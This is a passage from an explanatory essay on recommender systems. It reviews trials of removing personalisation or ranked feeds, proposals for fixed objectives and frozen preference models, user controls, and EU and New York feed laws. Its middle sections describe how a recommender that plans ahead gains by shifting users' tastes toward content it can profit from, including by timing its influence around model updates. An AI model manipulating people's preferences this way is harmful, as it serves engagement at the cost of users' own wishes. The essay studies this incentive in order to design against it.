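Zielnicki and colleagues used the model to estimate how replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones would affect engagement, measured as the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. Random recommendations would lower engagement by 16%, and showing everyone the same list of popular titles would lower it by 12%. Matrix factorisation, the method that Netflix described using about ten years earlier, would lower it by only 4%.

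The 12% is the best single estimate of what Netflix would lose by dropping personalisation. Matrix factorisation still gives each user a personal list, and even the untuned version in the study recovers three quarters of the gap between random recommendations and the current system, so fairly crude personalisation provides most of the benefit. The popular list would also concentrate viewing on fewer titles, raising the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of this concentration, by 42.5%.

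The loss is much smaller than 80% partly because people like many of the recommended titles anyway. Suppose an average user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing a title that Netflix hasn't recommended to them. By the researchers' estimates, recommending it would raise that chance to about 3 in 1,000, while the users Netflix chooses to recommend it to have a chance of about 30 in 1,000. Of those 29 extra plays per 1,000 users, about 15 occur because the chosen users would like the title even without the recommendation. Another 2 come from the effect a recommendation has on an average user, and 12 come from choosing users who respond to it unusually strongly. Without the recommendation, some of these users would search for the title, and others would watch something else.

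These figures are forecasts from a model, since Netflix did not give anyone the popular list. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, because users would come to trust poor recommendations less. But users might also get better at searching, which would reduce the losses. Netflix suits simple methods because its catalogue is small and many viewers come back to finish a series. A short-video app would probably lose more, judging by how little people watched of the videos Kuaishou inserted at random.

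Even a 4% loss would be expensive for Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* compares it to the gain from replacing popular lists with matrix factorisation, which Netflix researchers valued in 2015 at more than $1 billion. But a loss to Netflix isn't necessarily a loss to its users, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to estimate how much worse off users would be.

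### Turning a ranked feed off, and turning one on

On social media, researchers have tested the effect of removing adaptation by experiment instead of modelling it. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These feeds turn off all four kinds of adaptation but still reflect each user's choices about whom to follow, so they are more personal than Netflix's popular list.

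People who lost the ranked feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. The effects on what they saw were mixed. Political content and content from untrustworthy sources increased on both platforms. On Facebook, uncivil content decreased, while content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences increased. Over three months, losing the ranked feed did not significantly alter people's polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

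That result could mean that ranking has little effect on what people think, or that ranking had already affected these users and removing it did not undo the effect. An experiment that only turns ranking off can't distinguish between these explanations.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did both. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through a survey company, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. Some people in each group therefore had to switch, and the researchers could compare them with similar people who kept their original feed.

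| Effect after seven weeks, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

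Turning on the ranked feed moved people's views to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize Republican issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning it off did not produce the opposite shift. The group that lost the ranked feed was about three times as large as the group that gained it, so the experiment would very probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

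(The difference in engagement is less certain. The plausible range for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.25, and for the loss from nothing to 0.12, so the two could be equal.)

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while ranking was on. X's ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed, and people new to it began following more conservative activists. The chronological feeds these people would have seen contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns ranking off still follows the accounts they added while it was on.

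A stored record can keep an effect going after its cause has stopped, as with the bedtime clips on the Chinese video platform. On X, the record was the list of accounts each user had chosen to follow. Removing adaptation would then stop the recommender from adding to its influence but leave much of its earlier influence in place.

This is better evidence that a deployed recommender can change political opinions than Liu and colleagues' short sessions with slanted menus. But nobody in the experiment had the ranked feed switched on and then off again, so the persistence is inferred from two different groups of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and they may have differed in less visible ways, such as how much they like to control what they see. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar traits, and the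 asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden differences.

The direction of the effect is also specific to one platform at one time. X's feed favoured conservative posts in 2023, and the change in views seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. The experiment provides no evidence that X gained from changing people's views, so the effect could be an unrewarded side effect of the kind that a short-sighted recommender also produces.

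### A faster start for learners of Japanese

The most direct trial of live updating alone comes from education. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Learning Material Recommendation in Online Language Education*, built a website that showed learners of Japanese one short news text at a time and asked whether they understood it. They recruited 368 users in three days through a Reddit forum and counted how many texts each person read before leaving.

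The software orders its 4,267 texts by vocabulary. It treats one text as harder than another if it contains at least 80% of the other's words, on the assumption that someone who understands the harder text will manage the easier one. A single answer can therefore settle many texts. To assess a user quickly, the software picks the text $s$ with the highest value of

$$p_s\, n_s^{+} + (1-p_s)\, n_s^{-}$$

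where $p_s$ is the share of texts the user has understood so far, $n_s^{+}$ is the number of texts the software could mark as understood after a yes, and $n_s^{-}$ is the number it could mark as too hard after a no. If the user has understood half the texts so far, a text that would settle 40 others after a yes and 100 after a no scores 70.

The adaptive version begins mostly with texts chosen this way. Over the first 50 texts, it moves towards recommending ones slightly harder than those the user has already understood. Wang and colleagues compared it with three others:

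| Version | Users | Median number of texts read |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive recommendation | 131 | 13 |
| Assessment only | 115 | 12 |
| Recommendation without assessment | 91 | 8 |
| Random texts | 31 | 8 |

The typical user of the adaptive version read 62.5% more than the typical user of the version without assessment (p = .035). However, the trial does not show that removing live updating alone would cause such a large loss.

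Wang and colleagues call the version without assessment "non-adaptive", but their recommendation rule picks texts just beyond what the user has understood. If that version followed the same rule, the study compared fast adaptation with slow adaptation, because the version without assessment still responded to every answer but had to work up from easy texts.

If the adaptive version shifts steadily from assessing to recommending over 50 texts, about nine in ten of the first 13 texts were meant to assess the user, which would explain why assessment alone did about as well. The printed formula reverses this order, but the description clearly puts assessment first.

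The statistical evidence is also fragile. The researchers made six comparisons between the four groups, and the p-value of .035 would not be significant after a strict correction for that, although this was the comparison they cared about most. The random group was too small to distinguish from any other. The researchers had also intended the three larger groups to be equal in size, but they were not. The site recorded only people who answered at least once, so some users may have left without being recorded, perhaps more of them from the group of 91. Counting them as having read nothing would lower that group's median, so this flaw probably makes adaptation look less valuable than it was.

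The case for live updating is stronger for a learner's level than for a viewer's tastes. The software had no data on these learners when they arrived, and someone who gets three incomprehensible texts in a row has a good reason to leave. Ana's video app already has a long record of what she likes. If that record were frozen on Sunday, her recommendations might be only slightly worse by Wednesday, or they might be much worse if what she wants depends on the kind of day she has had. The trial also measured only use. Wang and colleagues did not ask whether users liked the texts, and they say their main aim was to keep people engaged, not to make them learn more efficiently.

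### Holding back two months of updates

Netflix regularly keeps a small share of its users on an old version of its recommender to measure progress. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* describes one such test, which ran for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the pre-test version while the other got each improvement as engineers released it, including new model designs, new input data and new weights on actions such as plays and thumbs ratings.

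Users with the updates watched 0.37% more hours, played something on 0.21% more days and tried 1.2% more titles than users of the old version. The gap held steady or grew over the 60 days, so users without the updates did not catch up as they got used to the old version.

This is only a rough guide to what is lost when retraining ends, because Netflix held back new designs and the paper doesn't separate their effect from that of refitting a model on fresh data. The old version probably went on learning in some form, since titles constantly enter and leave the catalogue and a model with completely fixed parameters would handle new ones poorly. Taobao's test of daily updates, which raised click-through, isolates the effect of refitting better. Retraining can also do damage, as it did in Weng and colleagues' simulated cities.

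The Netflix test is unusual because it also recorded what people thought of the titles they watched. Users with the updates gave 0.57% more positive thumbs, but they also played more titles, and the share of titles they played that earned a positive thumb fell slightly. This is probably because better recommendations led people to try a few extra titles they were less sure about. With or without the updates, people tend to like the titles they play later less than the ones they play earlier.

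### Giving up the longer horizon

If planning ahead were worth very little, companies could cheaply drop the kind of adaptation that rewards a recommender for changing people.

In some of their tests at Pinterest, Wang and colleagues made the comparison fairly directly by adding predictions of what people would do later in the session to rankers that otherwise predicted only immediate engagement. Pinterest counts a session as successful if the user does at least one thing such as saving, searching or clicking through. The added predictions raised the number of successful sessions by 0.15% on the related-items page and by 0.14% for notifications. On the home feed, where they covered later downloads and screenshots, the number rose by 0.36%.

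Pinterest would therefore lose well under 1% of its successful sessions by going back to training for immediate engagement. A company that trains for return visits weeks later, as Kuaishou does, might lose more. Ben Ayed and colleagues' system, which also plans only within a session, had a much larger effect on how many videos people watched. But videos watched is a narrower measure than successful sessions, and a new training method can improve recommendations for reasons unrelated to planning ahead.

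The YouTube trial by Ie and colleagues is still the cleanest comparison, but neither it nor Pinterest's tests can show how much of the gain came from changing what people like.

Another Pinterest test gives limited evidence about the value of new interests. Wang and colleagues doubled the weight of training examples in which people engaged with items unlike their established interests. This rewards the recommender for broadening people's tastes, or at least for finding tastes it had missed. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%, and successful sessions rose by 0.1%. These effects, measured over three or four weeks, were real but very small.

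Giving up long-term targets could also hurt users by bringing back clickbait. Pinterest tried penalising items that people open and leave almost at once without doing anything further. With the version it settled on, people spent 0.35% more time on the service and hid or reported fewer items. But a company could keep a penalty like this without optimising for outcomes weeks ahead.

### What people use and what they say they want

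Nearly all of these results concern engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, instead asked people what they wanted to see. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

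Twitter users preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. Ranking thus increased the time people spent on Twitter but, on average, gave them hardly any more of what they said they wanted.

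The content of the tweets helps to explain this. Ranked political tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than chronological ones, and their readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. People may reply to an infuriating tweet, or stop to read the argument under it, and still wish they hadn't seen it. A recommender that learns from replies and reading time will show them more tweets like it.

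When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's Twitter feed by their stated wishes, anger and hostility in the feed fell. But most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's stated wishes clearly differ from their clicks, but they are not automatically a better guide.

Xia and colleagues define long-term user satisfaction as the sum of clicks or ratings over a session. A recommender can score well by that definition even if no user has said they were satisfied.

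The table gathers the results for removing or reducing each kind of adaptation. A dash means that there is no result to enter.

| What users lost | Engagement | Satisfaction | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, on Netflix (Zielnicki and colleagues, modelled) | 12% lower | – | – |
| All four kinds, on Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | Substantially lower | – | No significant change |
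| All four kinds, on X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 0.06 SD lower, not significant | – | No significant change |
| All four kinds, on Twitter (Milli and colleagues) | – | Tweets 0.06 SD less wanted overall, political tweets 0.18 SD more wanted | Readers felt 0.17 SD better about opponents just after reading |
| Live updating, on a Japanese reading site (Wang and colleagues) | Median of 8 texts instead of 13 | – | – |
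| Two months of updates, on Netflix (*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*) | 0.37% fewer hours | 0.57% fewer positive thumbs | – |
| Planning ahead, on Pinterest (Wang and colleagues) | 0.14% to 0.36% fewer successful sessions | – | – |

The table has no satisfaction results for removing personalisation, live updating or planning ahead alone. Retraining has a result only if we count thumbs ratings as satisfaction and accept a test that also changed much else. There are no results on attitudes for removing any of the four kinds of adaptation alone. Gauthier and colleagues asked about wellbeing, but contentment with life is a poor measure of whether people like their feed. The fall in hidden and reported items at Pinterest indicates fewer complaints rather than satisfaction.

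More surveys might not fill the gaps quickly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on a workshop of experts from industry and academia, finds strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back. It also concludes that changes to ranking seldom affect overall satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. A trial that asks only how people feel about the whole service could therefore easily miss a loss or an improvement that matters to them. Asking about single items, as Milli and colleagues did, is more sensitive.

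### Why a short trial can mislead

Most users in these trials had spent years with an adaptive feed and had habits suited to it. Someone who relies on ranking to keep dull posts out of sight has little reason to unfollow the people who write them. When a trial switches that person to a chronological feed, the dull posts come back at once. After a few months of unfollowing, the chronological feed might suit them well. The X users who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment used the service slightly more often than the others. This group was self-selected, but its behavior suggests that people can be content without ranking once they have set up their accounts for it.

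A trial can also understate the loss from removing adaptation, because people who dislike the change may leave before they are surveyed. Suppose 1,000 users lose their personal feed. 700 don't mind and still rate the service 6 out of 10, while 300 hate the change and rate it 2. The true average is 4.8. If half of the unhappy users quit before the survey, the average among those who remain is 5.3. If a control group averages 6, the measured loss is 0.7 points instead of 1.2.

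Something of this kind may have happened on X, where 22.7% of those who had to switch feeds dropped out, against 20.9% of those who didn't. The gap is small and could be chance. Gauthier and colleagues also checked how much it could matter using Lee bounds, a method that discards people from the group with less dropout until the rates match. One calculation discards those with the highest scores, and another discards those with the lowest. The two results give the range of effects that uneven dropout could be hiding, and the political findings held across that range. But the researchers were paying people to stay on their assigned feed, so the dropout rates are weak evidence of how many would have left X if the company had made the change for everyone.

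All of these samples also exclude people who had already left because of the ranked feed and might have welcomed its removal. Gauthier and colleagues admitted only people who used X at least several times a month, and Milli and colleagues only those who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Both studies therefore measure the effect of removing ranking only on people who had tolerated it so far.

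Early results can also reverse for particular groups. When Pinterest first penalised items that people abandoned within a second, the home feed's overall figures improved. Over a longer period, however, less active users used the service less and returned less often. The penalty had also drawn activity away from other parts of the service. Pinterest then halved the one-second limit for less active users, and the trend turned positive.

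Finally, a trial changes the feeds of only a few people. The posts in a chronological feed still come from people who have learned what the ranked feed rewards. As Milli and colleagues point out, this could make the two feeds more alike than they would be if ranking had never existed. If a platform dropped engagement ranking for everyone, angry posts would reach fewer people, and some of their authors might stop writing them. Users could then gain more than any of these trials measured, or lose more if the makers of good videos and posts depended on ranking to find an audience and gave up without it.

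## Simpler objectives that do not follow the user's reactions

A platform that turns off adaptation still has to order its items somehow. It could show the newest first, the most popular first, or those its editors recommend. It could also keep a personal feed but score it by something other than the user's latest clicks. Such proposals try to give the recommender a fixed objective, a ranking goal that does not change with the user's responses to the recommendations.

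To test whether an objective is fixed, suppose a recommender shows Ana the same ten videos in two possible worlds. In one she watches every video to the end, and in the other she skips them all. A recommender that earns a point for each completed view scores 10 in the first world and 0 in the second. With a fixed objective, it would score the same in both. Ordinary training maximises the sum on the left, and training with a fixed objective maximises the one on the right:

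$$\sum_t r(y_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_t g(x_t, z_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the item shown at step $t$ and $y_t$ is the user's response. The term $z_t$ covers anything else the ranking uses, such as when someone posted the item or which topics Ana chose when she joined, as long as her responses can't change it. "One point per click" fails the test even though the rule never changes, because the points depend on what the user does.

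A recommender with a fixed objective, like one with a path-specific objective, has no incentive to control the user's preferences, however far ahead it plans. It may still change them as a side effect.

The table shows what each of the main proposals does to the four kinds of adaptation. Several of them are fixed only in part.

| Rank by | Personalisation | Live updating | Retraining | Planning ahead |
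|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, from followed accounts | Removed, apart from the list of accounts | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Popularity | Removed | Kept, through shared counts | Kept, because the counts reflect earlier rankings | Removed |
| Editors' judgement of quality | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Topics the user has stated | Kept | Only when the user edits the list | Removed | Removed |
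| A frozen preference model | Kept | Removed | Removed | Can stay |
| Survey answers | Kept | Slower, as new answers arrive | Kept, if new answers go into the model | Can stay |
| Approval across opposed groups | Removed | Kept, through shared ratings | Kept, if new ratings go into the model | Can stay |

### Simple rules also shape what people see

Chronological order is the easiest rule to explain, and platforms already offer it. For example, Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes an option to see short videos from followed accounts, newest first. In trials, people used chronological feeds less than ranked ones, but their political attitudes barely changed.

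The rule favours the accounts that post most. Suppose Ana follows ten accounts. Nine post once a day, and the tenth, which covers celebrity news, posts 21 times. The celebrity account then supplies 70% of the day's posts, so if Ana reads ten posts, she will typically see about seven from that account, even if she likes it least. If exposure changes her tastes, the change will depend on how often each account posts. The recommender gains nothing from this, but the account owners do, and they can respond by posting more often.

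Ranking by popularity creates a stronger feedback loop. For example, two equally good songs might start with 11 plays and 10 plays. A site puts the more popular song at the top of the page, where 30% of visitors play it, while 10% play the song below. After 1,000 visitors, the totals are about 311 and 110. If the other song had started with the extra play, the totals would have been reversed. A later visitor might reasonably take the gap as a sign of quality.

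Popularity therefore passes the test for a single user but fails it for the whole population. Ana's plays hardly affect a count in the millions, so a popularity ranking barely adapts to her. But all users' reactions together determine the next ranking, which then influences how they react next.

Editors can break that loop if they judge items without looking at the audience figures. Their tastes still influence the audience, and more uniformly than a personal feed would. An editor who loves jazz moves every listener towards it, whereas a personalised recommender might move some towards jazz and others towards techno. Editorial rating is also hard to scale. At one minute per video, an editor working eight hours a day for 250 days a year would need more than 800 years to rate a hundred million videos, so a large platform would have to train a model to imitate its editors. The objective would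 stay fixed only if the model were trained on the editors' ratings and not on clicks.

A platform can also ask users to choose topics. This keeps the feed personal, and Ana's list changes only when she edits it. But the list doesn't determine the order of items within a topic. If the platform ranks jazz videos by predicted watch time, it is still optimizing for engagement within that topic. Topics also describe what people want only roughly. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that a reader may want to keep following a local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, a request that concerns the style of coverage as well as its subject. Users also can't ask for a kind of music they have never heard of.

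### A preference model learned once

A platform can learn what a user likes, stop updating that estimate and reward the recommender according to it. This frozen preference model can account for tastes that people would never think to list. In 2020, Carey and colleagues suggested a version for social media that rewards the recommender for the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the actual number.

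In the example of topics A and B, where repeated showings raise the chance of a click on B from 0.3 to 0.8 and A stays at 0.5, the two ways of counting give opposite answers over ten showings:

| What the recommender shows | Actual expected clicks | Score from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Only B | 6.5 | 3.0 |

The frozen model keeps scoring B at 0.3, even when the user's real chance of clicking has reached 0.8. Showing B to build the user's taste for it therefore scores 0.2 lower than showing A every time, with no later gain, so the recommender always shows A. In this example, the platform loses 1.5 of the 6.5 clicks it could have had, or 23%.

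Freezing the model also weakens the loop that makes a myopic recommender entrench its own choices. In the earlier example where A's appeal drifts from 0.50 to 0.70, a myopic recommender that tracks the user's current tastes keeps recommending A over a new topic with a 0.60 chance of a click. One with a frozen model still scores A at 0.50, so it switches to the new topic. Freezing the model doesn't reverse the user's drift towards A, but it stops that drift from determining the next recommendation.

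This all depends on how the platform learned the figure of 0.3. Carey and colleagues warn that the click predictor must not include the effect of changing the user's opinions. If the training log came from people who had seen B ten times in a row, it would show a click rate of 65%, and the frozen model would favour B from the start. They suggest either having the model assume that posts don't affect one another or training it on data from people who each saw only one post. Only the second would work in this example, because a model that ignored the order of posts would still learn the average of 65%. But collecting one response from each person is expensive and would reveal little about any individual's tastes.

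Even with a frozen click predictor, another part of the reward can still depend on the user's reactions. For example, a company might add a bonus for actual return visits. If a user who had grown fond of B came back more often, the bonus would again reward the recommender for creating that fondness.

### When the model goes stale

Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a frozen model can't keep up with people who change for their own reasons. They imagine a user who becomes interested in politics without any prompting. The user clicks on most of the few political articles that appear, but the recommender doesn't show more because its model is outdated. Suppose the user used to click on 10% of political articles and 40% of football articles, and now clicks on 70% of the political ones. The recommender keeps choosing football and gets a little over half the clicks that politics would bring. The user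 loses out too, because the service rarely shows them the political articles they want, even though it has them.

The objection is strongest for people whose tastes are least settled. A model that records what a child likes at nine will be poor at predicting what the child likes at eleven. Farquhar and colleagues classify the frozen model as one of their path-specific objectives. They recommend holding preferences at their initial state only where designers can record that state and expect relatively little change.

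Designers could instead let the model anticipate ordinary changes in a person's interests. But Kasirzadeh and Evans ask how anyone could simulate how those interests would develop naturally without relying on behaviour that the recommender has already influenced. They also doubt that designers know how to learn a sufficiently detailed model of preferences, and conclude that there is no quick fix.

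A more practical response is to update the model occasionally, either on a schedule or when the user asks, to limit how stale it could get. With monthly updates, the user who has just started following politics would still be shown football for a few weeks, which seems tolerable.

### Whether updating brings the incentive back

Updates can restore the incentive, depending on how the recommender's training treats them. Suppose there are 20 showings and the platform updates its model after the tenth. If the recommender shows A throughout, it scores 10. If it instead shows A five times and B five times before the update, it scores only 4 on those ten showings, but by then the user has a 0.8 chance of clicking on B, and the updated model reflects this. Showing B ten more times then adds 8, for a total of 12. A recommender that plans across the update therefore gains by building the user's taste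 for B before the update.

Waiting for the user to ask doesn't remove this incentive. A user whose liking for B has grown from 0.3 to 0.8 may well ask for more of it, and training that counts the later rewards would favour whatever led to the request. A request is deliberate, so it is probably better evidence than a click that the user welcomes the change, but it doesn't show whether the recommender caused the change.

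The solution is to score each whole plan with the user model the recommender has when it makes the plan. Before the update, all 20 showings are scored with B at 0.3, so showing A throughout is worth 10, and showing B five times lowers the total to 9. If a friend's enthusiasm has raised the user's liking for B to 0.6 by the time of the update, the recommender starts planning with the new figure and shows B. It can therefore adapt to a change in the user's preferences without having had an incentive to cause it.

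Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "time-inconsistency-ignoring", from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, for an agent that plans as if its current standard of success will last forever, even though its designers may replace that standard next month. Engineers would have to keep scores from the old and new standards separate. Methods such as SlateQ add an estimate of future value to each reward, and an estimate trained on logs from before and after an update would mix the two. If a company chose between recommenders by comparing their users' activity over a year, that selection could also bring back the incentive to shape users' preferences, as it could with any other short-sighted training.

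Even a perfect separation leaves side effects. In the example where A's appeal drifts up to 0.70, an update after ten showings would record the higher figure in the model, and the new topic at 0.60 would no longer replace A. Updating the model often, rather than once a year, keeps it current but also records more of the recommender's own influence. The best interval depends on how quickly people change without the recommender and how quickly they change because of it, and nobody has measured either on a real platform over such periods.

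### Surveys and approval across divides

Ranking by survey answers can capture preferences that clicks miss. Few people will answer questions about every item, so a platform would normally train a model on the answers it has and use the model's predictions to score everything else.

But a survey answer about a recommended item is still a reaction to a recommendation. For example, a user might rate items about B at 3 out of 10 at first and at 8 after a month of seeing them. A recommender that plans ahead for high survey scores therefore has the same incentive to increase the user's preference for B as one that plans for clicks. To keep the objective fixed, the platform would have to use only answers from before the recommender had influenced the user, and then freeze the model. This would be a frozen preference model built from better data, and it would become outdated in the same way.

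Another proposal, often called bridging, ranks items by whether people from opposed groups both approve of them. X uses a rule of this kind for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for other people's posts. A simple version scores an item by the lower of its two approval rates:

$$\text{score}(j) = \min(a_{j1},\, a_{j2})$$

where $a_{j1}$ and $a_{j2}$ are the shares of each group that approve of item $j$. Suppose 90% of the left and 10% of the right approve of one post, while 45% of each side approve of another. With groups of equal size, the first post has the higher average approval, 50% against 45%. Under the bridging rule it scores only 0.10, against 0.45 for the second.

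This removes most of the reward for pleasing one side by attacking the other. But approval is also a reaction, so the objective isn't fixed for the population. A recommender trained to raise bridging scores over the long run could do so by changing one group's opinions until more of its members approved of the first post. That would be preference shaping even though many people would welcome more agreement, and the recommender would gain whichever side changed its opinions. The rule also helps little on subjects such as sourdough, where there are no opposed camps whose agreement would be informative.

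### The controls that users have

Platforms have recently given people more ways to say what they want. On October 13, 2026, Facebook introduced controls for its main feed and Reels, its short-video section. According to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), users can add topics to, or remove them from, the interests the system has inferred, or describe what they like to a chatbot. If they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask why.

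Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses large language models to interpret the requests. *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the company's promise that recommendations will adapt "within the same session". Instagram launched a similar feature in December 2025, at first only for Reels. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* describes its extension to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026. The feature includes an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence what the user sees, which is close to what Ashton and Franklin proposed.

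These controls leave the four kinds of adaptation in place and make live updating faster. They come closer to a fixed objective only if an instruction keeps its effect when the user's later behaviour conflicts with it. Trattner illustrates this problem with someone who reads everything about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, and the reader may tell the app to stop recommending the subject. It is unclear whether that instruction would still hold if the reader later paused on one more headline.

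According to Trattner, Meta says it combines users' instructions with existing signals. How long an instruction stays effective then depends on how the system weights the two. In an invented example, Ana removes baking from her interests, and the app subtracts 0.3 from the score of every baking video. Baking videos have a predicted click rate of 0.7, so they now score 0.4 and rank below videos about novels, which score 0.5. Then her sister sends her a few bread videos and she watches them. The predicted click rate rises to 0.85 and the score to 0.55, so baking returns to the top of her feed, although she never withdrew her request. Any system that adds instructions to behavioural signals can produce the same result.

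If the app instead filtered out baking until Ana said otherwise, no amount of watching would bring it back, and a recommender that planned ahead would have nothing to gain by tempting her. Meta's *User Control* lists a similar setting that hides posts containing chosen words or emojis, whereas "Not interested" is feedback that the recommendation systems take into account. A word filter is crude, though, because blocking "bread" would miss a video captioned "sourdough".

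Other controls have similar limits. Trattner notes that TikTok's topic controls don't eliminate a subject entirely, and that after a reset, Instagram starts personalising again from the user's next interactions. Social Media Today reported that when Meta introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons for Reels, it told users the buttons would change ranking scores only temporarily.

Trattner would let the system keep adjusting how it applies soft requests such as "show less", but wants an explicit pause or removal to last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. People should also be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to find out what will be recommended in its place. Removing a topic from recommendations shouldn't block it in search or unfollow anyone. To check compliance, auditors could record whether an excluded topic came back early.

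That seems right for anyone who uses the controls. The rule would also let people act on some of their meta-preferences, since Ana could ask for less baking while still being tempted by it. But as Trattner acknowledges, better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

### What the law requires

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not use profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. Article 27 applies more widely and requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering items, it must give users direct access to a setting for switching between them. Trattner points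 out that neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

Article 38 is mainly a rule about personalisation. A platform can comply by offering a list of popular items that changes hourly as people react. It could train the list's ranking to bring as many users as possible back the next week, which would influence everyone in the same way. The article also leaves the personalised feed as the default, so it does little for people who don't switch.

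EU guidance goes further for children. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether a platform has met its duties to protect minors. In a 2025 public consultation, the Commission also listed addictive design among the subjects of its planned Digital Fairness Act. That initiative, which includes work on unfair personalisation, was still in preparation in mid-November 2026, according to Trattner, so it does not yet impose duties.

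New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, restricts what it calls addictive feeds for minors. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* (2024) covers, with certain exceptions, services that choose or rank other people's posts for someone based at least partly on information about that person or their device. From January 25, 2027, platforms will need verifiable parental consent to provide such a feed to anyone under 18, and separate consent to send minors notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.

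The attorney general issued the final rules on July 28, 2026. They apply to platforms where monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds, as Global Dating Insights reports in *New York Finalizes Act to Restrict Addictive Social Feeds for Minors*. Adults will have to show their age to keep a personalised feed. According to *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026), large platforms must use third-party systems to check ages, and government identity documents are optional.

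The law may not take effect on time. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in federal court on November 23, 2026 to stop the state from enforcing it. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026), the group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening adults' privacy. NetChoice had already objected in July, in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, that courts had overturned similar laws in other states or were hearing challenges to them. New York says the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms.

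If the law survives, a minor without parental consent could still see posts from accounts they follow and results for their searches. Both can fall outside the definition, according to the attorney general's guidance as summarised in *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*. The restriction would therefore remove personalisation based on a child's own behaviour, and with it the live updating of that child's record. It would do less about retraining or planning ahead, because the definition concerns the information a platform uses, not the goal it trains for. A list of the most popular posts across all users also seems to fall outside the definition, so a child who loves toy-unboxing videos could still find them at the top of the app if enough other people were watching them.
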